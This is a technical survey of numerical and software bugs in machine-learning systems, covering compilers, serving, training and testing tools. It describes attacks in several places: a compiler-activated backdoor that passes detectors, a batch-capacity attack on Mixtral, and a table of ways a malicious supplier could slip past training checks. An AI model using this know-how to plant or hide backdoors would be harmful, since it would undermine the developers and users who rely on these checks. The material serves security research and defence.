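Test requests must also take the same path as users' requests, because a benchmark that goes straight to a correctly configured server cannot reveal a routing error. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

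Two other things slowed the search. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults, and the symptoms differed so much between platforms that the reports did not point to a single cause.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes rather than one large one. One was a bug in constrained sampling, which rules out tokens that would break a required format. The bug produced token sequences unfamiliar to the model, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. OpenAI believes this affected less than 0.25% of sessions. It also removed some older hardware on which the model did slightly worse in tests.

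Foreign words in the middle of an answer therefore had different causes at the two companies. When users complain about worse answers, the cause may not even be in the prediction code. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). This time Anthropic blamed three changes to the product built around the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

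### Compilers that change the answer

Claude's approximate search gave correct results on ordinary processors and failed only after compilation for TPUs. Compilers make a model faster by merging operations, reusing memory and replacing complicated operations with simpler ones, and each of these changes can go wrong. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studied cases in which PyTorch's compiler produced wrong results with no error or warning. Of the 296 problems that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025, 57 were of this kind and 58 were compiler crashes.

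The team searched 2,542 closed reports from two years and kept the 116 silent bugs that developers had confirmed and explained. They then checked whether five automated testing tools could find the 77 bugs suitable for such a test.

| What the compiler gets wrong | Bugs in the sample | Bugs in the test | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating individual operations | 44 | 33 | 17 |
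| Keeping track of memory | 39 | 22 | 6 |
| Recording what the model does | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 116 | 77 | 26 |

Translation errors often involve unusual settings or extreme values. Unstable arithmetic or mismatched precision caused 13 of the 23 errors that arose when the compiler generated low-level code. Stevens and colleagues had expected these kinds of faults in prediction code.

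In 17 of the 39 memory bugs, a program uses two names for the same stored numbers and the compiler fails to track this, so a change made under one name does not appear under the other. Others involve the layout of tables in memory, such as the one that froze Simon's encoder.

The remaining large group of bugs arises because the compiler records which operations a model performs and may reuse that record when it no longer matches what the model does. One model was supposed to return the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it ran. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5.

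Most testing tools would miss this bug because it appears only on the fifth run, and they run the compiled model once and compare the result with the original's. Li and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to change existing tests to resemble past bugs. It found 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

The sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so it cannot show how common silent compiler bugs are. It may also overrepresent bugs that are easy to notice. An input adversary might be able to trigger the bugs that depend on extreme values, if the model accepts such values. Many of the others depend on how the model's code is written, which a supplier adversary can choose.

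### Proofs that ignore rounding

A compiler can also change a model's output without having a bug. If it merges two operations, the computer rounds at different points and the last digits may differ. This rarely matters, but it can break a mathematical guarantee.

Programs called verifiers try to prove that no small change to an image can alter a classifier's answer. Many of them do not account for the rounding errors in computer arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents slightly changed images that alter a classifier's answer even though a verifier had proved that none could.

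One attack darkens an image until the verifier can only just prove that no permitted change to the pixels would alter the classifier's answer. Some permitted change then produces an image for which two classes are almost tied. If the correct class leads by 0.0000001 in exact arithmetic but rounding can shift the scores by 0.000001, trying tiny random changes to the pixels may eventually produce a rounding error that puts the wrong class ahead.

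They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour pictures, with each of five methods of running the classifier. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once for each method. The highest success rate was 32 out of 64, for a fast method with larger rounding errors.

A more conservative verifier, CROWN, certified none of the darkened digits as safe. But when Jia and Rinard also designed the network, as a malicious supplier could, they misled CROWN with all five methods.

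Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving slightly more than necessary, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 but promising safety only up to 0.09999, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any amount. A verifier can instead allow for the worst possible rounding error, but the proof then holds only for one way of running the model. Another solution is to restrict the model to coarse steps. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.05 and the error never exceeds 0.01, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.05 restores the correct result.

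### A harmless model that compilation changes

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed that rounding differences can also hide a backdoor. They compiled models with three widely used, unmodified compilers and compared the outputs before and after compilation. The outputs always differed, but by less than about a millionth, and the labels for 100 random inputs all matched.

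In one example, a model calculates (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1. To save a step, the compiler works out 0.3 − 0.1 in advance, and the compiled model adds the result to 0.1x. For x = 1 in binary64, the original model gives 0.30000000000000004 and the compiled model gives 0.3. If a later part of the model is activated only by values above 0.3, it is activated in the original but not in the compiled version.

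Chen and colleagues trained models so that gaps like this would change their answers to inputs containing a trigger. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious. After compilation, the models always gave inputs with the trigger the attacker's label, while other inputs got the same labels as before. This held for six models, and the attack also worked when the victim used a different compiler from the one the attacker had prepared for.

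As with the compressed models, the attacker is a supplier who publishes a file that passes inspection, and the user's own software activates the backdoor. Users would have to test the compiled version to find it, but that is harder because compilation often removes the gradient functions that some detectors need.

The team also looked at 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found patterns in 31 of them that made the compiled model give a different answer. Nobody had planted these patterns. The team started its search from inputs for which the model's two best answers were nearly tied, so the result shows that compilation can change the answer in close cases. It does not show that a third of popular models are unreliable on ordinary inputs.

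### When one user's input changes another's answer

Servers usually process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch can affect the answers. The number of tokens in the batch may determine the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds. In a test reported in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most probable token for 1.0% of prompts. One different token can change the rest of an answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature zero.

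Other users have little control over this effect. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the differences come from how the computer adds up a token's own numbers, not from the content of other people's requests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the mix of requests in a batch had no overall effect on the models' safety behaviour, in a test that could detect a difference of 4.7 percentage points. A few answers changed, more often towards unsafe ones, but these changes disappeared with software whose results do not depend on the batch.

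Some mixture-of-experts models, the type that includes gpt-oss-20b, give other users more influence. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of the experts. To avoid overloading an expert, some designs limit how many tokens it accepts from a batch:

capacity = k × C × (tokens in the batch) / (number of experts)

Here k is the number of experts each token uses, and C is the slack that allows for uneven demand. With 96 tokens, 8 experts, k = 2 and C = 1.6, each expert accepts up to 38 tokens. Tokens beyond the limit may skip that expert.

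Suppose two users each send two tokens, all four tokens are routed to the same expert, and the expert can process only two. If the program assigns places in order, the first user's tokens fill both places. The expert doesn't process the second user's tokens, so that user's answer depends on what the first user wrote.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) uses this effect to change an answer from the language model Mixtral-8×7B. When the model had to solve 1+1, its most probable next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%. The researchers controlled the other seven texts in the batch, changed them at random and kept the changes that reduced the lead of "2". After 60 rounds, tokens from these texts had filled one of the experts, so a token from the target prompt had to skip it, and "1" became the most probable answer.

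The test conditions strongly favoured the attacker. By default, Mixtral has no capacity limit and is not vulnerable, so the team added a limit. They also saw the model's output scores and always placed the target last in the batch. The attack failed when each expert could accept at least half of the batch's tokens or when the program shuffled the batch. Hayes and colleagues call this a toy setting and say it is unclear whether such attacks threaten deployed models. Still, the attack requires only an adversary who can supply inputs. It does not need an implementation bug, since the limit works as its designers intended.

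Removing the limit, as in the default Mixtral, prevents the attack, but some later designs still have a limit. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes limits during prediction to reduce delays. According to *Capacity Overflow* (2026), mixture-of-experts image models typically enforce a strict limit, which a supplier can use to hide a backdoor. Routing that lets the experts choose the tokens has a different weakness. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could use it to recover another user's prompt from the same batch.

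Requests can also interfere through shared memory. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, an unsigned summary of a report by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes garbled and repetitive output from its GLM-5 models. The server had reused parts of the cache before confirming that earlier requests had finished writing there. Standard tests did not reproduce the fault, which appeared only under heavy load.

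Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a protection against such mix-ups on servers where hundreds of requests share one cache. Each block of the cache has a tag that changes whenever the server reassigns the block. Before reading a block, the program compares its tag with the one expected for the request. If they differ, the program stops the request, so the user gets no answer rather than one based on someone else's data. In Cloudflare's tests, the check reduced speed by less than 1%.

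## Programs that crash, hang or never finish training

Cloudflare's check ends a single request, but a bug can also stop the whole program for everyone by crashing it, trapping it in an endless loop or using up its memory. This is denial of service, which Stevens and colleagues note is easier to detect than a wrong label. It can still help an attacker. Someone releasing new malware gains time if Malheur stops working. If a mail server delivers messages unchecked whenever its spam filter crashes, crashing the filter gets spam through just as evading it would.

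### A sound file that never finishes loading

Xiao and colleagues found an endless loop in NumPy's pad function, which lengthens a list of numbers. One of its modes fills the new places by mirroring the existing values, so padding (1, 2, 3) by two on each side gives (3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1). The mirror image leaves out the value at the edge, so a list of three can supply at most two new values per side at a time. If more are needed, the function repeats the mirroring until the remaining padding is within that limit.

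For an empty list, the limit is −1, and the missing padding is always larger than that, so the loop never ends. Xiao and colleagues made sound files that hung popular TensorFlow sample programs, including one that classifies city noises. The files presumably caused the program to pass an empty list to the function.

openSUSE's patch for CVE-2017-12852 makes NumPy raise an error when a program tries to mirror an empty list. A program that doesn't catch the error will still stop, but its owner gets a message instead of a process that looks busy for hours. NumPy included a fix in version 1.13.2.

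OSV's *CVE-2017-12852* (2017) scores the loop 7.5 out of 10, while Debian's *CVE-2017-12852* calls its security impact negligible. The score assumes that an attacker can reach the function over a network, which depends on the application using NumPy, since NumPy itself accepts no connections.

The NumPy loop is one of the 15 bugs with CVE numbers that Xiao and colleagues listed. Their list gives these threats:

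| Threat | Bugs | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 8 | OpenCV (7), OpenEXR (1) |
| Denial of service | 4 | OpenCV (2), NumPy (1), Python's wave.py (1) |
| Heap overflow | 2 | OpenCV (1), libjasper (1) |
| Integer overflow | 1 | OpenCV |

The last two rows list the fault instead of its effect. A heap overflow writes past the end of reserved memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker do something worse. The main risk from at least 12 of the 15 bugs is therefore that the program stops.

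### From one large score to a model full of NaN

A single large number can also ruin training. In the earlier binary16 example, a score of 12 was enough to make an unprotected softmax function produce NaN. Binary32 allows higher scores. It can represent e⁸⁸, but e⁸⁹ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸ and overflows to infinity.

If a sample's scores for three classes are 89, 2 and 1, and the program does not subtract the largest score before computing the probabilities, the first probability is NaN and the other two are 0. The loss is then NaN if the first class is correct, and −ln 0, which is infinity, if the second is.

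Subtracting the largest score gives 0, −87 and −88, so no exponential can overflow. If the second class is correct, the loss is 87, which is high but usable. With a wider gap, such as scores of 200 and 2, e^(−198) underflows to 0 and the loss is infinite again. Programs can also avoid this by calculating the loss directly from the scores, which gives 198.

The unprotected version turns all the weights into NaN in two steps. For each class, the update takes the predicted probability, subtracts 1 if the class is correct or 0 if it is not, and multiplies the result by the sample's features. In the first step, the result of the subtraction is NaN for the first class, whichever class is correct. Even NaN times 0 is NaN, so every weight for the first class becomes NaN, while the other classes still have ordinary weights. In the second step, the first class has a score of NaN for every sample, which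 makes the total and all three probabilities NaN, and the update then turns the remaining weights into NaN.

### Whether training stops

Stevens and colleagues predicted that if the cost is consistently NaN, the minimisation step "stagnates indefinitely without updating the model". They gave no example, and the prediction holds only for some programs.

Many programs stop training once the cost has almost stopped changing. If the new cost is NaN, the change is NaN too, and whether training stops depends on how the test is written, as it did for the film-review program. A loop that continues while the change is above 0.001 stops, but one that runs until the change is below 0.001 keeps going. Other programs ignore the cost and run for a fixed number of steps. The outcome also depends on whether the program applies or skips an update that contains NaN. The table assumes that every batch gives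 a cost of NaN and that the program updates the weights before it tests whether to stop.

| Loop | Program applies every update | Program skips updates with NaN or infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Continues while the change is above 0.001 | Stops at once, weights are NaN | Stops at once, weights stay as they were |
| Waits until the change is below 0.001 | Never stops, weights are NaN | Never stops, weights stay as they were |
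| Runs for a fixed number of steps | Finishes on time, weights are NaN | Finishes on time, weights stay as they were |

Only the program that skips bad updates and waits for a small change behaves as Stevens and colleagues predicted. Without such a safeguard, the model changes for the worse. The program may also finish early and appear to have succeeded. Stevens and colleagues count early termination as a possible form of denial of service, but if the owner then uses the broken model, the result is closer to poisoning.

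A failure is least noticeable when the program runs its stopping check before it updates the weights. The program then keeps the last good weights, and its owner receives a half-trained model whose predictions look normal.

An input adversary can cause these failures only if the program has an unprotected softmax and a sample scores above about 88.7. If a film-review classifier with such a softmax adds 1.3 to the score for each positive word and does not normalise its counts, a review with 69 positive words would be enough. With min–max scaling, every feature in the training data lies between 0 and 1, so the score could get that high only with very large weights. The ready-made cost functions in major frameworks normally include the protection, so the risk is mainly in code that people write themselves.

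If a program applies every update, one sample that causes a bad update can destroy the model. A program that skips bad updates and runs for a fixed number of steps is much harder to sabotage. With random batches of 32 samples, an adversary who supplies 1% of the data would spoil just over a quarter of the batches, and the model would learn from the rest. The adversary would need to supply about 19% of the data to spoil 99.9% of the batches. But if the training loop continues only while the change is above a limit, a single bad sample can still end training early.

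### One infinite gradient in a long run

In 2026, the training library DeepSpeed began skipping bad updates by default when training in bfloat16. DeepSpeed's *Enable bf16 check_grad_overflow by default (matching fp16)* describes the failure that prompted the change, in which a single infinite gradient value ruined a run at about step 22.

DeepSpeed already skipped updates with infinite gradients by default in binary16, where overflow is a familiar problem. Small gradients underflow in that format, so the program multiplies the loss by a large factor, initially 65,536, and divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. A gradient of 0.00000001 would otherwise round to 0, but 65,536 times that value is well within the format's range. The factor can also make large gradients overflow, so the program checks for infinities, skips the affected step and lowers the factor.

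Bfloat16 covers almost the same range as binary32, so it does not need this scaling, as DeepSpeed's documentation still says. Bfloat16 training can still overflow, and DeepSpeed had a check for this, but users had to switch it on.

In the run that failed, the infinite gradient made both of the Adam optimizer's running averages infinite. Adam then divided infinity by infinity, so the new weight was NaN. At the next step the NaN spread through every layer. Repairing the weight alone would not have saved the run, because Adam keeps nine-tenths of its old gradient average at each step, so the average would have stayed infinite. The owner would have to restore both the weights and the averages from an earlier checkpoint.

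The failure occurred in every test with this set-up, but training continued when the check was switched on. The check typically adds less than 1% to the time for each step, a small delay compared with losing a run.

An input adversary would have had little control over this failure. It depended on how DeepSpeed divided the gradients among the GPUs. It also required a model with separate branches for different kinds of data, and loss masks that varied between samples, as when half of the samples in a robot-training dataset contain no valid action to learn from. Someone contributing data could have influenced only the masks. DeepSpeed's account does not explain why the one gradient grew so large.

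Code that handles infinities can also have bugs. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix issue #5242 grad_norm and loss is nan*, an earlier change was meant to turn an infinite total gradient length into 0 by multiplying it by 0. But zero times infinity is NaN, so the code that limits large gradients failed when the length was infinite.

Another fault caused false alarms. Some of DeepSpeed's checks added up the gradients and tested whether the total was finite, according to the description of a later change on the code-review site SemanticDiff. Two gradients of 2 × 10³⁸ each fit in binary32, but their sum does not, so the program could skip a step even though every gradient was finite. If that happened at every step, the safeguard would cause the stagnation that Stevens and colleagues predicted. This is unlikely, because gradients that large usually mean that training has already gone wrong. The newer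 check looks at the largest and smallest values instead of the sum.

Skipping a step lets the run continue but does not show where the infinity came from. Hugging Face's *Debugging* describes a tool that checks a model's weights and intermediate results for infinity and NaN. As with DeepSpeed's old setting, users have to switch it on.

### Documents that are too long or too short

Training can also fail because of the length of a text. Nine of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found at Amazon occurred only at particular lengths, and just one of the nine was silent. Depending on the problem, the run stopped or slowed down, the loss became NaN, or some weights received no gradients.

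Part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next compared every token with every block of the text. Longer texts have more blocks as well as more tokens, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the memory these comparisons need. The longest text in one dataset had 67,877 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and the run ran out of memory at its second step.

Training DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on much shorter texts. The standard recipe worked on texts of a few hundred tokens. On a more realistic dataset, with texts of up to 4,914 tokens, the run stopped the first time it calculated gradients. Several GPUs had each requested hundreds of gibibytes at once, more than twice their free memory, and no message identified the operation responsible.

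The engineers traced the request to the attention layer, which looks up information about other tokens. When it calculated gradients, it reserved space for this many numbers:

(b × L) × (b × n) × 512

Here b is the number of texts the GPU processes together, L is the length of each text in tokens, and n is the number of stored entries per text. Each value takes two bytes. If n equals L, four texts of 300 tokens need about 1.4 GiB, but four texts of 4,914 tokens need about 368 GiB. Because b appears twice in the formula, processing one text at a time instead of four would cut the memory to a sixteenth.

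The formula's results, rounded up to the size of the memory blocks, exactly matched all 16 requests in the logs. Finding the cause took one test, equivalent to about half an hour on a single eight-GPU machine, although the original run had used eight machines. Wen and colleagues cite another company's platform, where engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure serious enough to escalate.

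One run hung because the software chose a special routine for short documents, and that routine could make predictions but not calculate gradients. Hangs are particularly confusing when many GPUs work together, because a fault on one leaves the others waiting. In the first run of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on several machines, every GPU appeared busy and the logs showed no error, but the first step never finished. Only one GPU had an incomplete data exchange.

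An input adversary could exploit a bug in how the program handles long texts by contributing one very long document. The document would not need unusual content, and the adversary would not need to know anything about the model's weights. The attack fails if the program cuts texts off at a length the developers have tested, as many training programs do. Without such a limit, random shuffling might delay the crash for days, and the owner would lose all the work since the last save. If the program then resumed with the data in the same order, it would reach the same document and crash again.

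Programs that fail late can use a lot of GPU time, even without an attacker. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft study of 400 sampled program failures, in which failures during model evaluation made up 24% of the sample but used 81% of its GPU time.

### One request that stops a server

A server that runs a finished model handles requests from many people, so a crash affects all of them. Several recent bugs of this kind involve vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

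OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3405* (2026) describes a bug in how vLLM checked the temperature, which users can set in each request. vLLM rejected any value below 0, but NaN passed because NaN < 0 is false, and positive infinity passed because it is above 0. Either value then reached the GPU code that picks the token, where it could crash the process running the model.

The attacker needs only to send a request. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54235* (2026) states that the attack requires no special access rights and rates its severity as medium, at 6.9 out of 10. In an assessment included in the record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of 23 June 2026 but considered the attack possible to automate. The vLLM developers fixed the bug in version 0.23.1rc0. OSV recommends that the server return an error to the user if the temperature they send is not a finite number.

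A single-pixel image could also crash a vLLM server. Software can store a colour image's dimensions as height, width and colours, or put the colours first. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) explains that the code for one family of models assumed the wrong order for such an image. It then expected 17 pieces of image data when there were only 9, and the resulting error shut down the whole server. Version 0.12.0 fixed this. The advisory suggests rejecting images that are too small and catching the error, so that only the faulty request fails.

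Some servers use a fast method to propose several tokens at once, which the main model then accepts or rejects. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes how a combination of specially crafted requests could make vLLM output a token outside the model's vocabulary. This crashed the process, and no client could use the service until someone restarted it.

Enginsight's *CVE-2026-52130* reports uncontrolled recursion in llama.cpp, in the code that turns a description of the desired output format into rules for the model. A recursive function calls itself, and each call uses memory until it finishes. If nothing limits the number of calls, the program eventually runs out of memory and crashes.

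A request can overload a server even if every part of it is valid. According to an entry in the NixOS security tracker, vLLM versions from 0.19.0 until 0.26.0 accepted any number of prompts in a single request. The server prepared every prompt and reserved a place for each answer, so one client with an account could use up its memory and processing capacity. The server needed a limit on the number of prompts per request, because checking each prompt for errors would not have prevented the overload.

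## How these bugs are found and how maintainers judge them

A test runs a program and compares the result with the right answer, which is easy to write down for code that sorts a list. Nobody can write down the right weights for a program that detects faces or classifies film reviews, which is why people use machine learning for such tasks. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes the code under test as "a numerical program whose correct output is unknown".

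An oracle is whatever testers use to tell right results from wrong ones. Tools find crashes easily because a crash needs no further oracle. But steered fuzzing found the hidden portrait only because a person had specified that the starting picture showed a face. Wrong results are common, too, and Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks in which 24.3% produced incorrect results without a crash.

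### Why a falling loss proves little

Developers usually judge a training run by its loss. But the loss usually falls even if the data, the weights or the error calculation is wrong, because training lowers whatever error the program calculates.

Suppose a model should learn that y is twice x from the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), but a bug shifts the answers by one place, giving (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 2). If the model multiplies x by a single weight that starts at 0, the average squared error falls from 18.7 to 7.1 as the weight approaches 1.57, so the error curve looks healthy. Someone who knew that the error should reach 0 would see the fault, but in real tasks nobody knows exactly how low the error can go.

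Wen and colleagues at Amazon used their testing system, Plumbline, to find 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed Plumbline's convergence checks. Those checks were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of those 21 was silent.

Comparing the loss with that of a correct run can reveal a bug, but slowly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent bug that took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to change the loss by 3%. Somebody also has to look at the curve. During the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the loss stopped improving for seven days before the developer noticed, according to Jiang and colleagues, the team that reproduced the BLOOM bug.

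### Rules taken from sound training runs

Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. They traced 32% to the user's own code and another 32% to frameworks. Mathematical operations and hardware accounted for 12% each, compilers for 8% and other causes for 4%. In one case, a program enlarged its pictures to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 224 by 224. This gave it 21 times as many pixels to process and slowed training considerably, but the loss and accuracy changed as they would in a normal run.

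The team's tool, TrainCheck, looks for broken rules instead of bad scores. It records the training behavior of sound programs, such as a framework's official examples. It then generates candidate rules that fit the recordings, for instance that every optimizer step must change the weights.

Many rules hold only under certain conditions. In a recording of a model split across GPUs, the rule that two sets of weights should be equal failed 38 times for every time it held, so a statistical filter would have discarded it. TrainCheck instead searches for a condition that is present in all the cases where the rule held and absent where it failed. In this case, the condition was a label showing that the GPUs held copies of the weights rather than separate pieces. With that condition, the rule exposes the BLOOM bug one step after gradient clipping begins.

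Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors. It detected 18 within one step of the fault taking effect and identified the exact cause of 10. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a step-counting error that ended a run early and a fault confined to the code that saves the model.

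TrainCheck's false alarm rate on programs without known bugs stayed below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. Someone still has to sort the results. In one investigation, it reported 100 broken rules, of which 52 pointed to the bug. It covers only Python code. It stores a short fingerprint of each table instead of the numbers, so it can detect that two tables differ but not by how much.

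### Checking each part against a reference

Rules learned from older programs may not cover a model with new kinds of layers. Plumbline therefore compares each part of a run with something the code under test did not produce. Depending on the part, this may be a file from the model's official release, the framework's published settings, a result calculated from a formula, an independent recalculation or the run's own saved state. These comparisons found 29 of the 32 silent problems first.

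Some parts have only one correct result and must match exactly. Gradients cannot, because different ways of running a model round differently. For these, Plumbline runs one training step on the first layers of the real model. It runs the same step with the reference version of the model, on an ordinary processor and in 32-bit numbers. For each group of weights, it then calculates the relative error:

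s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the framework's gradient and g_ref is the reference gradient. If g_ref is (3, 4) and g is (3, 4.1), their difference has length 0.1 and g_ref has length 5, so s is 0.1/5 = 0.02.

Whether 0.02 is too much depends on the normal noise. Plumbline measures the noise by running the unchanged recipe twice and by running the reference in both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. It takes the larger of the two differences and fails the step if s is more than four times that difference. With noise of 0.004, the limit would be 0.016, so the step in the example would fail.

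The margin is narrow. The error reached 3.44 times the noise in runs without known defects, and was at least 4.35 times the noise in runs that failed because of a known defect. These figures exclude any defects too small to fail the check.

TTrace uses a similar comparison for models split across many GPUs. Its reference is a run on a single GPU, where mistakes are less likely. To set limits on how much the runs may differ, it repeats the reference run with tiny random changes to the input, about the size of a rounding error, and measures how much the model magnifies them. To locate a bug, it gives each part of the model the same fresh input in the single-GPU and multi-GPU runs, so an error in one part cannot spread to the next. TTrace found 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

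These methods need an independent reference to compare against. One of the five models at Amazon, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no reference version at the time, so Plumbline could not check the gradients of its layers. If a framework uses the reference code itself, a bug in that code affects both sides of the comparison and goes undetected.

### Language models that look for bugs

Testing one training run covers only the library functions that the run uses, and PyTorch has thousands. A common general test runs a function on a CPU and a GPU and compares the results. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 30 of which this comparison could not detect. If the fault is in logic that both processors share, both produce the same wrong result.

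The tool TransFuzz starts from 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports. A language model identifies what went wrong in each, under what conditions, and how a test could detect it. TransFuzz then finds functions that do a similar job and has a language model write a matching test for each. One old report concerned a function that checks whether an Nvidia GPU supports the bfloat16 format. On a computer without a GPU, it raised an error instead of returning false. TransFuzz used this report to find a fault in the equivalent function for Intel GPUs.

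Similar functions do not always follow the same rules. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so a test can treat any difference between a × b and b × a as a bug. The same test would reject correct code for remainders, because 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. TransFuzz uses a language model to review each result and remove such mistakes, but 29% of the silent bugs it reported were false alarms.

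Of the 31 real bugs, 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years. Some would not change what a model learns, since seven were misleading messages and one only made a function slow. Four gave wrong outputs and one gave a wrong gradient.

Language models can also find bugs without running the code. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin et al., 2026) presents Phoenix, which looks for mismatches between PyTorch's Python code and the faster C++ and GPU code beneath it. For example, one function's documentation required a list of positions to be one-dimensional whenever the input was, but the C++ code did not check this. A tool needs to read both sides to find this bug, because the requirement is documented on the Python side and the check is missing from the C++ code.

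Phoenix uses 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general types of security weakness as patterns. Its language models record what each layer of code assumes about a table, such as its shape or number format, and look for assumptions that the code fails to preserve. Yang and colleagues found 31 new bugs this way. The tools in their comparison that run the code had missed 30 of them. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the bugs and accepted 20 of the team's patches.

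### What a test of the model alone can reach

Gwardys's tool, torchtest2, needs only a model and one batch of data. Its checks typically take about a second to run and test for properties that a sound model should have whatever the right answers are. One check replaces the first sample in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other samples stay the same. It revealed that GCViT, an image model in the popular timm library, had a bug that made its predictions for one picture depend on the others in the batch.

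Gwardys tested the checks by planting 2,561 bugs in 191 models of types he had not used while developing the tool. The tool caught 78% of the bugs. A monitor that watches training for common symptoms caught 48%, and an older set of checks caught 40%.

These figures overstate how well the method works on real bugs, because most of the planted bugs were in places that the tool examines, and real bugs are often elsewhere. Gwardys went through 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Thirteen raised an error, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. Only three of the silent ones were within the tool's reach, as were only 3 of the 18 errors that the TrainCheck team had published. Gwardys could run five of these six, and the tool flagged all five.

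Most of the other bugs were in the training loop, the data preparation, the code that divides work among GPUs, or the framework. One program shuffled its inputs and labels separately, which paired samples with the wrong labels, much as in the earlier example of shifted answers. A test of the model alone cannot detect this bug, because it is outside the model.

### An adversary who knows the checks

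All of these tools are meant to find accidental bugs. An accidental bug behaves the same whether or not someone is testing the program, but a supplier adversary can write one that behaves differently during testing, or put it where a particular tool does not check. The table lists ways to do this, inferred from how the checks work rather than from recorded attacks.

| Check | How a supplier adversary could get past it |
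|---|---|
| Watching the loss | Keep the normal task in the loss so that it falls as usual |
| TrainCheck | Put the fault in code that is not Python, or in the programs that supply the rules |
| Plumbline | Activate the fault only late in training |
| Comparing processors | Change code that both processors use |
| torchtest2 | Leave the model alone and alter the training loop |

Plumbline recalculates the loss independently, so it could expose a planted second task like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's if the task were active during the check. But its gradient check lasts one step and its test runs on each kind of data last 100 steps, so code that activated the task only at step 1,000 would pass.

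A developer could make a planted task harder to hide by using separate code to recalculate the loss at random moments during the real run. If the task affects a tenth of the batches, the chance that 50 random checks all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works only if the planted code cannot detect when a check is coming.

An input adversary usually cannot change the code or the checks, so they need an unusual input that the tests do not include. Tools that search for such inputs help both attackers and developers. TransFuzz learns from public bug reports, and the language models for its whole search of PyTorch cost about $89. Developers can run the same search first, but they also have to fix what it finds before an attacker uses it.

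### Which bugs count as vulnerabilities

In their 2016 work, Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs and disclosed five of them to the developers. The three that allowed code execution or denial of service got CVE numbers. The four that only skewed results did not, although one of them, a memory bug in Malheur, let an attacker change other people's samples. The team also writes that developers marked many of these four WONTFIX, meaning that they did not intend to act on the reports. "Many" can mean at most three here, because Malheur's maintainer fixed the memory bug.

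The results from TransFuzz show a similar gap nearly a decade later. Zhang and colleagues found 48 crashes and 31 silent bugs across three libraries. Eleven of the crashes (23%) got CVE numbers, but only one of the silent bugs did. In that bug, CVE-2025-2149, PyTorch does not correctly save and reload part of a compressed model. Someone who can only send inputs to a model has no obvious way to trigger it, so the risk from outsiders does not explain why this bug got a number and the wrong gradient did not. The CVE counts may partly reflect which bugs the team submitted.

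Totals for whole libraries also depend on reporting. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 34 known vulnerabilities in TensorFlow in 2020, 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. These appear to be running totals, which would mean about 209 new ones in 2021 and 164 later. The paper lists 443 official CVEs across five frameworks, so the four besides TensorFlow, including PyTorch and OpenCV, had only about 36 between them.

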